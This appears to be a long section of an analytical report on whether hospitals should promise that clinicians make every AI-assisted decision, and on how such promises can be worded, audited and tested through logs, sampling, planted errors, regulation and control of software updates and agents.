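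A more serious objection is that the commitment can make the wrong person accountable. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company that built it. The physiotherapist with 90 recommendations to approve is in this position. The patient can complain about her, but she didn't set the workload, choose the software or decide how much time to allow for each case.

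AI can also expose a doctor to blame for using her own judgement. Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). In one imaginary case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% of participants sided with the patient who was suing, compared with 73% when the AI had detected it. Real juries hear far more evidence, but a radiologist who had read the study would still have a reason to agree with the software whenever she was unsure.

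To reduce this pressure, the AMA's House of Delegates voted on 9 November 2026 to campaign for laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also calls for the companies that made or sold a defective AI product to bear the liability when it harms a patient. But the policy might not protect a doctor who accepts a wrong answer from a tool whose instructions say it misses 3% of cancers, because the tool is probably not defective and she has not declined its advice.

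The accountability argument shows that patients need an identifiable person or organisation with the power to explain mistakes, correct them and pay compensation. A hospital can take on this role without requiring a clinician to sign each decision. If it does require a signature, it should give the clinician enough control over the decision that it is fair to hold them responsible for it.

### Individual judgement

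The best treatment for a patient depends partly on what she values and how she lives, and much of this never appears in her record. Software that uses only the record will therefore recommend the wrong treatment for some people. A clinician should make the decision because a clinician can ask the patient about her values and her life.

Some chemotherapy drugs can permanently numb the fingers. Most patients would accept that to reduce the chance of their cancer coming back, but a professional violinist might prefer a slightly less effective drug. Training software on survival rates would not teach it to check for such preferences.

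In a statement quoted by TechTarget, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, made a similar case for care "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". In the AMA's *Defining the physician’s role in the digital and AI era of medicine* (August 2026), the association and the non-profit Digital Medicine Society named shared decision-making as part of a doctor's enduring role.

A clinician who replied to the JAMA viewpoint for Advisory Board (2026), an American health care research company, added that experienced staff notice things that instruments do not. The clinician recalled moments in intensive care when the readings were stable but something about the patient seemed wrong: "AI saw stable data. I saw the patient." Many nurses and doctors could tell similar stories, but the stories can't show how often intuition is correct, because people remember the times their instinct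 proved right better than the times they worried about a patient who was fine. A study could measure this by asking staff to record each suspicion before they know the outcome.

The premise most open to challenge in the case for exclusion is that a clinician will learn things about the patient that the software lacks. Software can also collect information about a patient's work and priorities, and it can give her more time to answer. A surgeon with ten minutes per patient may never learn that one of them plays the violin. A hospital that defends exclusion on this ground would need to know that its doctors ask about such things and that the answers change what they recommend.

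The argument also covers fewer decisions than the commitment does. A patient's values matter a lot when she chooses between surgery and radiotherapy, but they don't affect whether a chest X-ray shows a tumour. In screening, they matter mainly through the level of risk she will accept. A man whose brother died of melanoma may want a dermatologist to look at his mole even if the software is 99.5% sure that it is harmless. The hospital could offer him that choice without sending everyone else's results to a dermatologist.

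### Trust

One argument for excluding automated decisions is that, if most patients want a person to decide, automation could harm their care even with accurate software. Patients who distrust how a hospital makes decisions may withhold information, miss appointments or stop taking their medicines.

Surveys support the claim that patients prefer a human, but the size of the majority varies with the question. In the largest international survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Busch and colleagues questioned 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in health care, but 73% preferred doctors to lead decisions even if that made the results slightly less accurate. This is better evidence than most surveys provide because the question included a drawback of having doctors lead.

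In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, but 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. People seem to object less to AI in a specific test than to a general description of AI making decisions, although Pew did not tell respondents that they might never see a doctor for the screening.

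Both surveys are at least three years old, and attitudes may have changed as more people have used chatbots to ask about their health. Neither included a question about waiting times, which are often the main reason for automating a decision. A more useful question would be, "Would you rather have software check your mole today, and see a dermatologist only if it finds a possible problem, or wait six weeks for a dermatologist?" The question should also include the share of cancers that the software and the dermatologist would each miss.

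Doctors disagree about how AI will affect their relationships with patients. In an AMA survey of 2,051 American physicians, 38% expected AI to help the relationship and 34% expected it to do harm, according to TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*.

Respecting a majority's preference does not necessarily require a rule for everyone. If 73% of patients want a doctor to lead, the other 27% either don't or have no clear view. A hospital could let each patient choose, as UK law in effect requires when the hospital relies on explicit consent for an automated decision using health data. But that choice would mean little if patients who asked for a doctor had to wait months longer than the rest.

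Trust also depends on whether the hospital keeps its promise. A patient who learns that a doctor approved her discharge in two seconds may trust the hospital less than if it had told her from the start that software would decide.

### Skill

The last argument concerns what happens to clinicians over several years:

1. Clinicians keep their skills by making decisions.
2. If software makes the decisions, clinicians will lose some of those skills.
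3. Patients will still need skilled clinicians when the software fails or meets a case it can't handle.
4. So clinicians should go on making the decisions.

HIQA, the Irish body that sets standards for health and social care, published Ireland's first national guidance on AI in these services in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks 'deskilling' health sector staff, report warns* (2026) highlighted the risk that staff will lose skills if they rely too much on AI. In the AMA (2026) survey, 88% of the American doctors surveyed were worried about losing skills, particularly those with ten years or less in practice. The survey did not measure the doctors' skills.

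The best-known evidence of an actual decline in doctors' skills comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors used it for only some colonoscopies, so the researchers could compare their unaided performance in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

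The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without AI. A drop of six percentage points within three months is large, and each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The AI may not have caused all of the decline. The study was observational, so the patients or the working conditions could have differed between the two periods. It counted 795 colonoscopies before the change and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried and missed more. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, or whether the doctors would recover if they stopped using AI.

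The study is a problem for defenders of the commitment because the AI was decision support. In every procedure, a doctor controlled the camera, looked at the screen and decided what to remove. If these doctors lost skill, they did so while using AI in a way the commitment allows. A rule against automated decisions therefore does not protect skills by itself. To protect them, a hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI and compare each doctor's results over time.

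An autonomous tool might affect skills differently. If software reported all the clearly normal chest X-rays, trainees would see mostly abnormal ones and could have trouble learning how much healthy chests vary. But radiologists would spend more of their day on difficult images, which might improve their skills. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

The JAMA viewpoint also predicts that AI will erode doctors' skills, but it expects this to help widen the gap between doctors and AI, which it treats as a reason to rely on AI alone. That conclusion follows only if patients will seldom need a doctor to take over. A hospital whose software failed for two days after a cyberattack, for example, would need staff who could still read a scan.

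### The cost of waiting for a clinician

A rule that clinicians must make every decision works only if enough clinicians are available. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated from its 2024 workforce census that the UK had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. Where staff are that scarce, reviewing one patient's results delays another patient's care.

DERM gives a rough idea of how much time checking automated results can take from other patients. Suppose a dermatologist needs five minutes to check a benign result and 20 minutes to see a patient. Checking 300 benign results would take her 25 hours. At the rate found in the evaluation of DERM's second readers, she would call back about 108 of those patients, which would take another 36 hours, and find one cancer. In the same 61 hours, she could have seen about 180 newly referred patients, of whom about 11 would have cancer.

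The 11 people with cancer whose care is delayed by the check would still see a dermatologist, whereas the software would have sent the other patient home. The check is probably worthwhile if the delay is a few days, but it may do more harm than good if the delay is three months and some of the 11 have melanoma. A hospital can work this out only if it knows how long its waiting list is and how quickly the disease progresses.

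Delay does even more harm if the alternative is no test at all, as it was for most of the young people with diabetes in the 2024 eye screening trial. For them, a fair comparison is between an AI test and a specialist appointment they were unlikely to attend.

The doubts that Pfeffer of Stanford and Adusumalli of Penn raised about vigilance and staff numbers also count against a blanket exclusion. Pfeffer considered a human essential only where someone has to act, such as by giving fluids to a patient whom AI has identified as deteriorating. Adusumalli said hospitals treat the human in the loop as "a bulwark for safety", but that relying on it is "not sustainable", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

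Their criticisms are persuasive, and the experiments on automation bias support the point about vigilance. But if people cannot reliably supervise a tool, a hospital might either let it act alone, with better testing and monitoring, or not use it until it is accurate enough to need little supervision. Neither man called for hospitals to drop human decisions generally.

The Stanford and Penn executives were mainly discussing a different shortage, that of follow-up care, which weakens the case for automation. A tool that finds more patients at risk creates demand for scans, appointments and treatment. Adusumalli asked how long a patient with an abnormal AI result would wait for a heart ultrasound, and then for an appointment to act on it. Before introducing a tool, Stanford now estimates how many extra cardiologists it would require. If a hospital's main shortage is of surgeons or ultrasound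 machines, removing the clinician who reviews the AI result will only move patients into the next queue sooner. This might partly explain why English trusts that introduced AI skin triage saw no consistent improvement in waiting times for a diagnosis.

### Authority that software has to earn

On 13 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, which offers an alternative to a fixed exclusion. Its main principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." Aarathi Kallur, who co-wrote a legal summary of it, says health providers should ask what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can do so and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome.

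Suppose a hospital wants an agent to adjust the doses of patients' blood pressure drugs, based on readings they take at home. Under the AMA's approach, the hospital would first define the task and the patients, perhaps adults under 75 with healthy kidneys. It would then look for evidence from similar patients. Lowering someone's blood pressure too far can make them fall, so the evidence would have to be stronger than for an agent that sends reminders.

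The hospital might start by having a pharmacist approve every change. If the results were good, it could let the agent change a dose by one step without approval, while the pharmacist decided on larger changes. It would keep monitoring the results, and could withdraw the permission if more patients started falling or a software update changed how the agent behaved. The AMA expects providers to keep reviewing the evidence and the limits on the agent's authority.

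Under the framework, accountability depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The supplier would be mainly responsible if an update made the agent misread the data, and the hospital would be if it enrolled a patient with kidney disease. A doctor would not take the blame for a dose change she had no chance to see. This deals with Elish's objection better than a rule that makes the nearest clinician responsible.

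The AMA still prefers doctors to AI. In a press release two months before the October framework, it drew "a clear line" between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine, and used the headline to tell readers not to call AI a doctor. The framework makes that line less clear, because many people would say that an agent that adjusts someone's treatment is practising medicine.

The framework is not binding, and Kallur's summary gives no threshold for how much evidence is enough. A hospital that has already paid for an agent and is short of pharmacists has a strong incentive to find the evidence sufficient. It would also struggle to collect the right evidence in advance. It can run the agent silently and compare the agent's proposed doses with the pharmacist's, but this won't show how patients behave once they know that nobody is checking.

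*Beyond the Exam*, a paper on the ethics of medical AI, rejects the principle of earned authority for some decisions. It proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that must stay under human authority however well AI performs. Its central question is whether an AI system can be "held accountable like" a doctor, rather than whether it can perform like one. On that view, a perfect record with blood pressure drugs would not qualify an agent to decide whether to withdraw life support.

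The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A hospital could follow the AMA's approach for doses and test results and still reserve decisions about life support for people, because families are owed a person who will discuss the decision and take responsibility for it. But it could not promise to make no automated decisions and then let an agent make them once it has proved reliable.

### What each side would have to show

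Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could establish, and others are about what health services owe to patients.

| Reason for the exclusion | What its supporters would have to show | What its opponents would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Patients do better when clinicians review the software than when it acts alone | Patients do at least as well without the review, including those the software clears |
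| Accountability | The reviewing clinician has enough control to deserve responsibility | Patients can get an explanation, a correction and compensation without a named decision-maker |
| Individual judgement | Clinicians ask about patients' circumstances and change decisions as a result | The decision doesn't depend on those circumstances, or the software takes them into account |
| Trust | Patients prefer a human decision even when they know the wait and the error rates | Patients who choose automation remain willing to seek care after it makes mistakes |
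| Skill | Reviewing software's output preserves skills that automation would erode | Hospitals can preserve the necessary skills in other ways |

The safety question is the easiest to test, but it would require a large trial. Suppose the NHS wanted to compare DERM alone with DERM plus a dermatologist, and would accept a loss of up to two percentage points in the share of cancers detected. If the true detection rate were 97% for both, a trial meeting conventional statistical standards would need about 1,500 patients with cancer in each group. Only 6% of urgent referrals have cancer, so each group would need about 25,000 referrals. Researchers would also have to follow the discharged patients long enough to find the missed cancers.

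The South East of England probably has enough referrals for such a trial within a year. If all its trusts move to autonomous use first, the NHS won't be able to run the trial there, because no patients will still be getting the dermatologist's check for comparison.

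## How a commitment is written and checked

A hospital can check whether it keeps its commitment without a trial on that scale. It needs wording precise enough for someone to show a breach, and records that would reveal one.

Many promises are worded in a way that doesn't rule out automated decisions. Suppose a neurology clinic uses software to score referral letters and tells patients that "AI supports our staff but never replaces them". The clinic could return letters based on the score alone, without anyone reading them, and not break that promise as long as it didn't replace any staff.

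### Rewriting a vague promise

A version that an auditor could check would settle seven points:

| Point | The clinic's wording |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Accepting a referral, returning it or changing its urgency |
| Software covered | The scoring program, and any fixed rule that could return a letter or change its urgency |
| Reviewer | A consultant neurologist or specialist nurse, who can accept a referral without anyone else's approval |
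| Timing | The reviewer reads the letter before the clinic replies. After two working days, an unread letter passes to the duty consultant and stays open |
| Record | The score, the time the reviewer opened the letter, the decision and a one-line reason |
| Exceptions | None at present |
| Who approves exceptions | The medical director, who announces each one on the clinic's website 30 days before it starts |

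The software row covers programs that follow fixed rules, to avoid arguments about what counts as AI. The timing row covers what happens if no one acts, which most commitments leave out. Without the timing row, the software could return every letter that had waited two days, and the clinic could blame the backlog.

A short version is enough for a patient leaflet, such as "A consultant or specialist nurse reads every referral letter before we reply to it. Software suggests how urgent each one is." The full version can go on a linked page.

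With precise wording, the clinic can break its promise by accident. If two nurses are ill and a manager clears the backlog by accepting the software's recommendations, the clinic will have to admit that it broke the promise. Some hospitals probably prefer vague wording for this reason.

### The Kansas template

Hospitals can base their policy on the *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) from the Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a non-profit research organisation. A hospital ticks the rules it wants and fills in who is responsible for each. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) explains the options.

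The template covers most of the seven points. It defines a "human in the loop" as a qualified person who reviews and approves AI output before it influences a patient's care, which specifies when the review must happen. For each high-risk tool, the hospital must record how people review the output and who makes the final decision. KHI advises that staff use only tools listed in the hospital's internal register, and that the register include AI built into the electronic record system.

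The template is weaker on exceptions. It bars AI from issuing diagnoses, prescriptions or treatment orders that a physician has not approved, and from triaging patients without real-time clinical oversight, but it allows exceptions with "specific approval". The list of barred uses doesn't specify who can give that approval or require the hospital to tell patients about it. Buying a high-risk tool requires four written sign-offs, from clinical, IT, compliance and final approvers, although one person in a small hospital may hold several of those roles. A hospital could require the same sign-offs for every exception and publish the result.

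Some of the rules would be hard to follow as written. KHI puts software that predicts deterioration in its high-risk tier, where a licensed clinician must review all outputs. A hospital that rescores 300 inpatients every hour would generate 7,200 scores a day. It would either break its own policy daily or count a score as an output only when it triggers an alert, which would leave the low scores unreviewed.

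KHI's companion guide lists patient scheduling as moderate risk, a tier for tools that do not directly affect care. But the template bans identifiable health information from moderate-risk tools, and software can hardly schedule a patient's appointment without it. A program that determines how soon someone sees a doctor belongs in the high-risk tier, and KHI advises choosing the higher tier when in doubt.

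For diagnostic tools, KHI calls it non-negotiable that a clinician reviews every output before it influences care. If a tool produces interpretations without a radiologist's or pathologist's review, KHI also strongly recommends a special clinical privilege, meaning formal permission under the medical staff's rules. The requirement and the recommendation are compatible only if another clinician checks the interpretation before it influences care.

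KHI also supplies a sentence for the medical record saying that the doctor decided independently after a full clinical assessment and treated the AI output as one input among several. A stock sentence, like a tick-box, is weak evidence that this happened. A specific finding, such as "crackles in both lungs, so no fluids", would be better evidence.

### York and Scarborough's register

Patients can't use an internal policy to find out which software a hospital uses, but York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, in the north of England, publishes a register of its AI products. On 31 July 2026 the register had 14 entries, each listing the product's purpose, the personal data it uses, the lawful basis, the logic, the possible harm and the human oversight, with a link to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

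| Product | What it does | Human oversight, in the trust's words |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI | Looks for bleeding in scans of patients with a suspected stroke | "Yes – clinician review" |
| MD Brain | Flags abnormalities in scans | "Yes – radiologist reviews" |
| Gleamer BoneView | Marks possible fractures on X-rays | "Yes – full radiology report issued" |
| DeepHealth AI | Looks for early lung cancer on CT scans | "Yes – formal reporting by clinicians" |
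| Heidi AI (limited pilot) | Drafts clinical notes | "Yes – clinician validates" |
| Robotic process automation | Checks job applicants' visa status, then longlists or rejects them | "minimal" |

A promise about patient care would not cover the visa check. Rejecting a job application is probably a significant decision, though the trust could argue that the program decides nothing because it only applies immigration rules that people set in advance. If the program does decide, the trust may still automate the check, because visa status is not in itself special category data, but it would have to give applicants an explanation and a way to reach a person.

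The trust did not write "yes" under human oversight in the visa entry, which makes the rest of the register slightly more believable. If it had been writing "yes" out of habit, it would probably have done so there too.

The lawful basis column provides a less obvious check. For every clinical tool, the trust cites the legal ground that covers health and social care, which would not be enough for software that made significant decisions alone. This is consistent with the human review the trust describes, and the trust would have to change the entry if one of these tools started making such decisions alone.

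The register shows that the trust has identified these products, given each a DPIA reference and told the public that clinicians check the diagnostic ones. It doesn't show how long the checks take, how often clinicians disagree with the software or whether the system would release a result that no clinician had checked.

The wording of a commitment doesn't always make clear when the check happens. In many emergency departments, a doctor or nurse treats a suspected fracture before the radiologist's report arrives. If BoneView misses a broken wrist and the patient goes home, a full radiology report the next day may correct the mistake, but it played no part in the decision to send her home. The trust may have a rule for this, but readers can't tell from the phrase "full radiology report issued".

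A reader also can't tell whether the list is complete. It includes no deterioration score and no rule for booking or discharging patients. The trust might use neither, or it might not count them as AI. It does list two robotic process automation tools, software that usually follows fixed rules, but both deal with staff and recruitment.

### Policies, DPIAs and safety cases

A policy and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) are the weakest evidence that a hospital keeps its commitment, because both describe what it intended to do. An auditor can learn more by reading them together. If the policy requires a consultant to read each letter, and the DPIA assigns that task to the administrative team, one of the documents is wrong. A DPIA from 2024 might also cover an earlier version of the software that ranked letters, but not the later version that returns them.

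In England, two NHS standards also require a clinical safety case for health software. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, and keep a hazard log. The log lists the ways the software could harm a patient, how severe and how likely each harm is, and the measures taken to prevent it. The safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

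For the neurology clinic, one hazard is that the software gives a low score to a patient with a brain tumour. Suppose the safety officer rates that risk as acceptable only because a consultant reads every letter. The safety case then depends on this check, so an auditor can ask the hospital for evidence that consultants read every letter and that doing so catches mistakes. If consultants stop reading every letter, the hospital has to assess the hazard again.

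The hospital's own staff write and approve its safety case, and they may assume that clinician review works because the policy requires it. An entry that reads "control: clinician review" with no figures adds little to the policy.

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when American hospitals use clinical AI. It recommends a searchable inventory of tools, a named person accountable for each, and an oversight team that overlaps as little as possible with the team that introduced the tool.

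### Permissions that block unreviewed actions

A hospital can also set up its systems so that software cannot act without a clinician. The neurology clinic could allow only its consultants' and specialist nurses' accounts to send replies to family doctors, so the scoring program could recommend returning a letter but not send it back itself.

An auditor can test the block by putting a made-up letter with a low score into a test copy of the system and leaving it alone. If the letter is still open after a week, the block has worked. She should also list every account that can send replies, including those that belong to programs, and find out what happens when the reviewer is on leave.

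Permissions that require a nurse to approve each reply are much stronger evidence than a document, but they show only that somebody approved it. The system can require the nurse to open the letter before the approval button works, but she can still close it a second later. Permissions also can't prevent harm from inaction. If a program wrongly scores a deteriorating patient as safe, it sends no alert, and staff have nothing to approve.

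### Logs of time, edits and overrides

Electronic record systems usually log who opened a document and when. These logs are better evidence that a review could not have happened than that one did. For the physiotherapist with 90 recommendations and half an hour, the log would show an average of 20 seconds each, which is too short for her to have read most of the notes. A longer time would not prove that she had read them, because she might have left the screen open while she answered the phone.

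For note-writing tools, an auditor can check how much clinicians edit the drafts. Suppliers may already have this data. Abridge, which makes one such tool, told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments (HealthDay, 2026).

Edits show only the mistakes that clinicians noticed. The same article describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes for the US Veterans Health Administration, in which the software wrote worse notes than people did across five simulated scenarios. The researchers were particularly concerned about omissions, which lead to no edit if the doctor misses them.

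Paul Boyer, a therapist quoted in the article, feared that managers would schedule more patients in the time the software was expected to save. A hospital could check for this by comparing review times in the first month with those a year later.

Overrides are hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Suppose the neurology software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers change ten. Even if all ten changes corrected errors, the reviewers left 40 errors uncorrected. If four of the changes instead replaced correct recommendations with wrong ones, the reviewers corrected only six errors and left 44.

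This calculation requires the software's true error rate, which the override log can't supply. To estimate it, the hospital needs specialists to judge a random sample of letters without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. They should also follow up some of the patients, since a letter may not have enough information to show who was ill.

A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either, since nearly all the patients whom DERM's second readers called back did not have cancer.

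KHI recommends that a hospital's chief medical officer review patterns of overrides, because frequent overrides of the same alert may mean that its threshold is wrong. An override rate close to zero deserves the same attention. KHI also wants clinicians to be able to override an alert without explicit or implicit penalty. Publishing a league table of overrides would risk penalizing them, whether managers praised the highest rates or the lowest.

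### How much a clean sample proves

If the logs don't show whether a review took place, an auditor can examine a sample of decisions by hand. Even if she picks 300 at random and finds evidence of a proper review in every one, the true rate of missing reviews could be about 1%.

If a share p of all decisions lack a review, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions were all reviewed is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If p were much above 1%, the sample would probably have included at least one missing review, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. When a sample has no missing reviews, the bound is roughly three divided by the sample size.

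In a hospital that makes 50,000 such decisions a year, 1% is 500 patients. The auditor would need to check a sample of about 3,000 decisions and find no violations to lower the bound to 0.1%, or 50 patients.

The calculation is valid only if she chose cases at random from all the decisions. If they all came from weekday clinics, the result doesn't apply to nights and weekends, when a tired doctor covering three wards may be most likely to sign without reading.

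### Planting errors

The most direct way for a hospital to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes is to mix recommendations it knows are wrong in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports test security staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

When a hospital tests whether its reviewers catch errors, it has to do so without harming anyone. It can use invented patients or old cases with the names changed, and a staff member must be ready to intercept any error that gets through. Reviewers should know that the hospital runs these tests, but not when.

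Suppose the neurology clinic plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 30. The observed catch rate is 75%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, reviewers with a catch rate in that range would miss between seven and 20 of them. If the clinic planted 400 errors and its reviewers caught 300, the range for the true rate would narrow to about 71% to 79%.

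The result also depends on which errors the clinic plants. Reviewers will easily spot a recommendation to send a man to a maternity clinic, but they are more likely to miss a low score for a woman whose headaches wake her at night if that detail is in the fourth paragraph of the letter. The test should include subtle mistakes like this, especially among patients the software would send away. If errors are much more common in the test than in ordinary work, reviewers may become more alert and do better than usual.

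Unlike the other checks, a planted-error test estimates how often the review catches errors. The hospital's safety officer could record that estimate beside "clinician review" in the hazard log.

### What inspectors and accreditors ask for

A hospital that runs all these checks on itself may be tempted to choose easy errors or stop looking once it has a good result. An outside inspector has less reason to do either, but an inspection that covers only documents is weaker evidence than a good internal test.

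The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, can already ask how a provider controls the risks of its software. Regulation 17, on good governance, requires providers to assess, monitor and reduce risks to patients. The regulation doesn't mention AI or specify any measure of human review, so what gets checked depends largely on the inspector's questions. In Ireland, HIQA inspects hospitals against national standards, but its July 2026 document on AI is guidance, not one of those standards.

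The UK may add requirements later. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has made 44 recommendations, which would put less weight on a product's initial approval and more on monitoring it in use. Hospitals would have to collect and respond to performance data, and their contracts would have to state who is responsible for each safeguard. According to Mondaq, the recommendations do not change the law by themselves, and the government is expected to publish a response.

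In the US, the Joint Commission accredits hospitals. KHI advises hospitals to prepare for the Commission's surveyors by filling in the cross-reference between their AI policy and their patient rights policy, and by keeping training records they can produce on request. A hospital could do both even if its doctors approved all of the AI's output without reading it.

The Joint Commission was also developing a voluntary AI certification in May 2026, according to HIT Consultant. The Coalition for Health AI, which develops industry guidance, has published corresponding playbooks that cover eight elements, including risk assessment and managing a tool throughout its life. Before relying on such a certificate, a patient or purchaser should ask whether the certifier looked at logs or tested reviewers, or only read the hospital's procedures.

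Complaints and incident reports, where inspectors often start, are a poor guide to harm from AI. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. A woman whose referral came back too late might complain about the clinic without knowing that software had scored her letter. Some American health systems therefore have an AI specialist review any safety report that might involve an AI tool.

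### US transparency rules for decision support

American hospitals are about to lose one source of information about their decision support software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems, had required developers to make details of these tools available. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* lists 31 items, known as source attributes, for a predictive tool. They made up a "model card" that included how the developer had built and tested the tool. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and suppliers.

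On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that withdraws these requirements. From 28 December, certified systems will no longer have to provide source attributes for any decision support, and developers won't have to meet the risk management requirements for predictive tools (The Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

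Regulators argued that few clinicians had used the model cards, according to HealthDay. This suggests that a busy doctor may not open one during a consultation, but a hospital committee needs to read one only when buying or updating a tool. Before the final rule, the American Hospital Association said the information was critical for trust and patient safety.

Hospitals and clinicians also objected that the change would shift the work of vetting AI onto them, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has indicated it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Meanwhile, developers may still have duties under their hospital contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws (The National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). A hospital that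 wants the same information should require it in its next contract.

Losing the model cards makes a reviewer's job harder, because a doctor who can't find out that a tool was tested only on adults has less reason to question its result for a 15-year-old. It doesn't remove any direct evidence that a hospital keeps its commitment, since the cards never recorded whether clinicians reviewed anything.

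The earlier rule also helped with audits. It required certified systems to let users give feedback on decision support and export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association. Hospitals that rely on this export should ask their supplier whether it will remain after December.

### Updates and agents

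A software update can cause a hospital that passed all these checks to break its commitment, even if its policy stays the same. Joyce and colleagues warn that frequent updates can alter a tool's risks, and they want each hospital to decide who manages new versions.

Some software updates affect the nurse's review without changing the rules for it. Suppose she has two hours to check the 40 letters that the neurology software recommends returning, or three minutes each. If an update makes the software stricter and it recommends returning 80, she has only 90 seconds each, and the clinic may no longer be able to keep its promise that she reads every letter.

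Other updates let the software act without human review. A supplier might add a setting, turned on by default, that automatically sends the software's recommendation if nobody has reviewed it within 24 hours. The clinic's website would still promise that a consultant or nurse reads every letter, but this might no longer be true.

KHI has two rules for such changes, and both have gaps. If a tool's use becomes more automated, the hospital must move it to a higher risk tier before continuing to use it. But software that recommends treatment is already in the highest tier, so this rule has no effect when the software starts placing the orders itself. The hospital would have to rely on the separate ban on unapproved treatment orders. The second rule, in KHI's sample contract, requires suppliers to announce material changes in advance, but the contract doesn't define "material" or let the hospital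 refuse them.

The UK's National Commission recommends change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how an AI device may change and within what limits. The FDA already uses them. Such a plan could stop an update from making the software less accurate, but a hospital would still have to check whether its staff could review the new output.

Agents that can place orders are a greater threat to the commitment because they can turn an administrative tool into one that delivers care. Suppose a hospital's register describes its AI scribe as a tool that drafts notes, and the supplier then adds an agent that orders the tests a doctor mentions during the consultation. The hospital's register, DPIA and safety case are now out of date, even though the product has the same name and appears in the same window.

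If an agent uses a doctor's account, the log will show her name on every order, and an auditor will not be able to tell which ones she placed herself. The hospital should give each agent a separate account that cannot place an order unless someone has approved it.

An agent can also treat one approval as covering many actions. A doctor might approve "usual follow-up for heart failure", after which the agent orders three blood tests and a heart ultrasound and doubles the dose of a water tablet. If the agent chose the dose, the doctor may never have considered whether this patient's kidneys could tolerate it. A commitment that covers agents therefore needs to specify whether the clinician approves each order or only the plan. Approving each order is safer for drugs.

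If a tool's permissions change, the hospital should treat it as a new tool, with a new register entry and a revised safety case. It should also repeat the permissions test after every update, by leaving a made-up case unreviewed and seeing whether anything happens to it. A supplier that updates its software remotely may not wait for the result, so the hospital needs a contractual right to delay updates.
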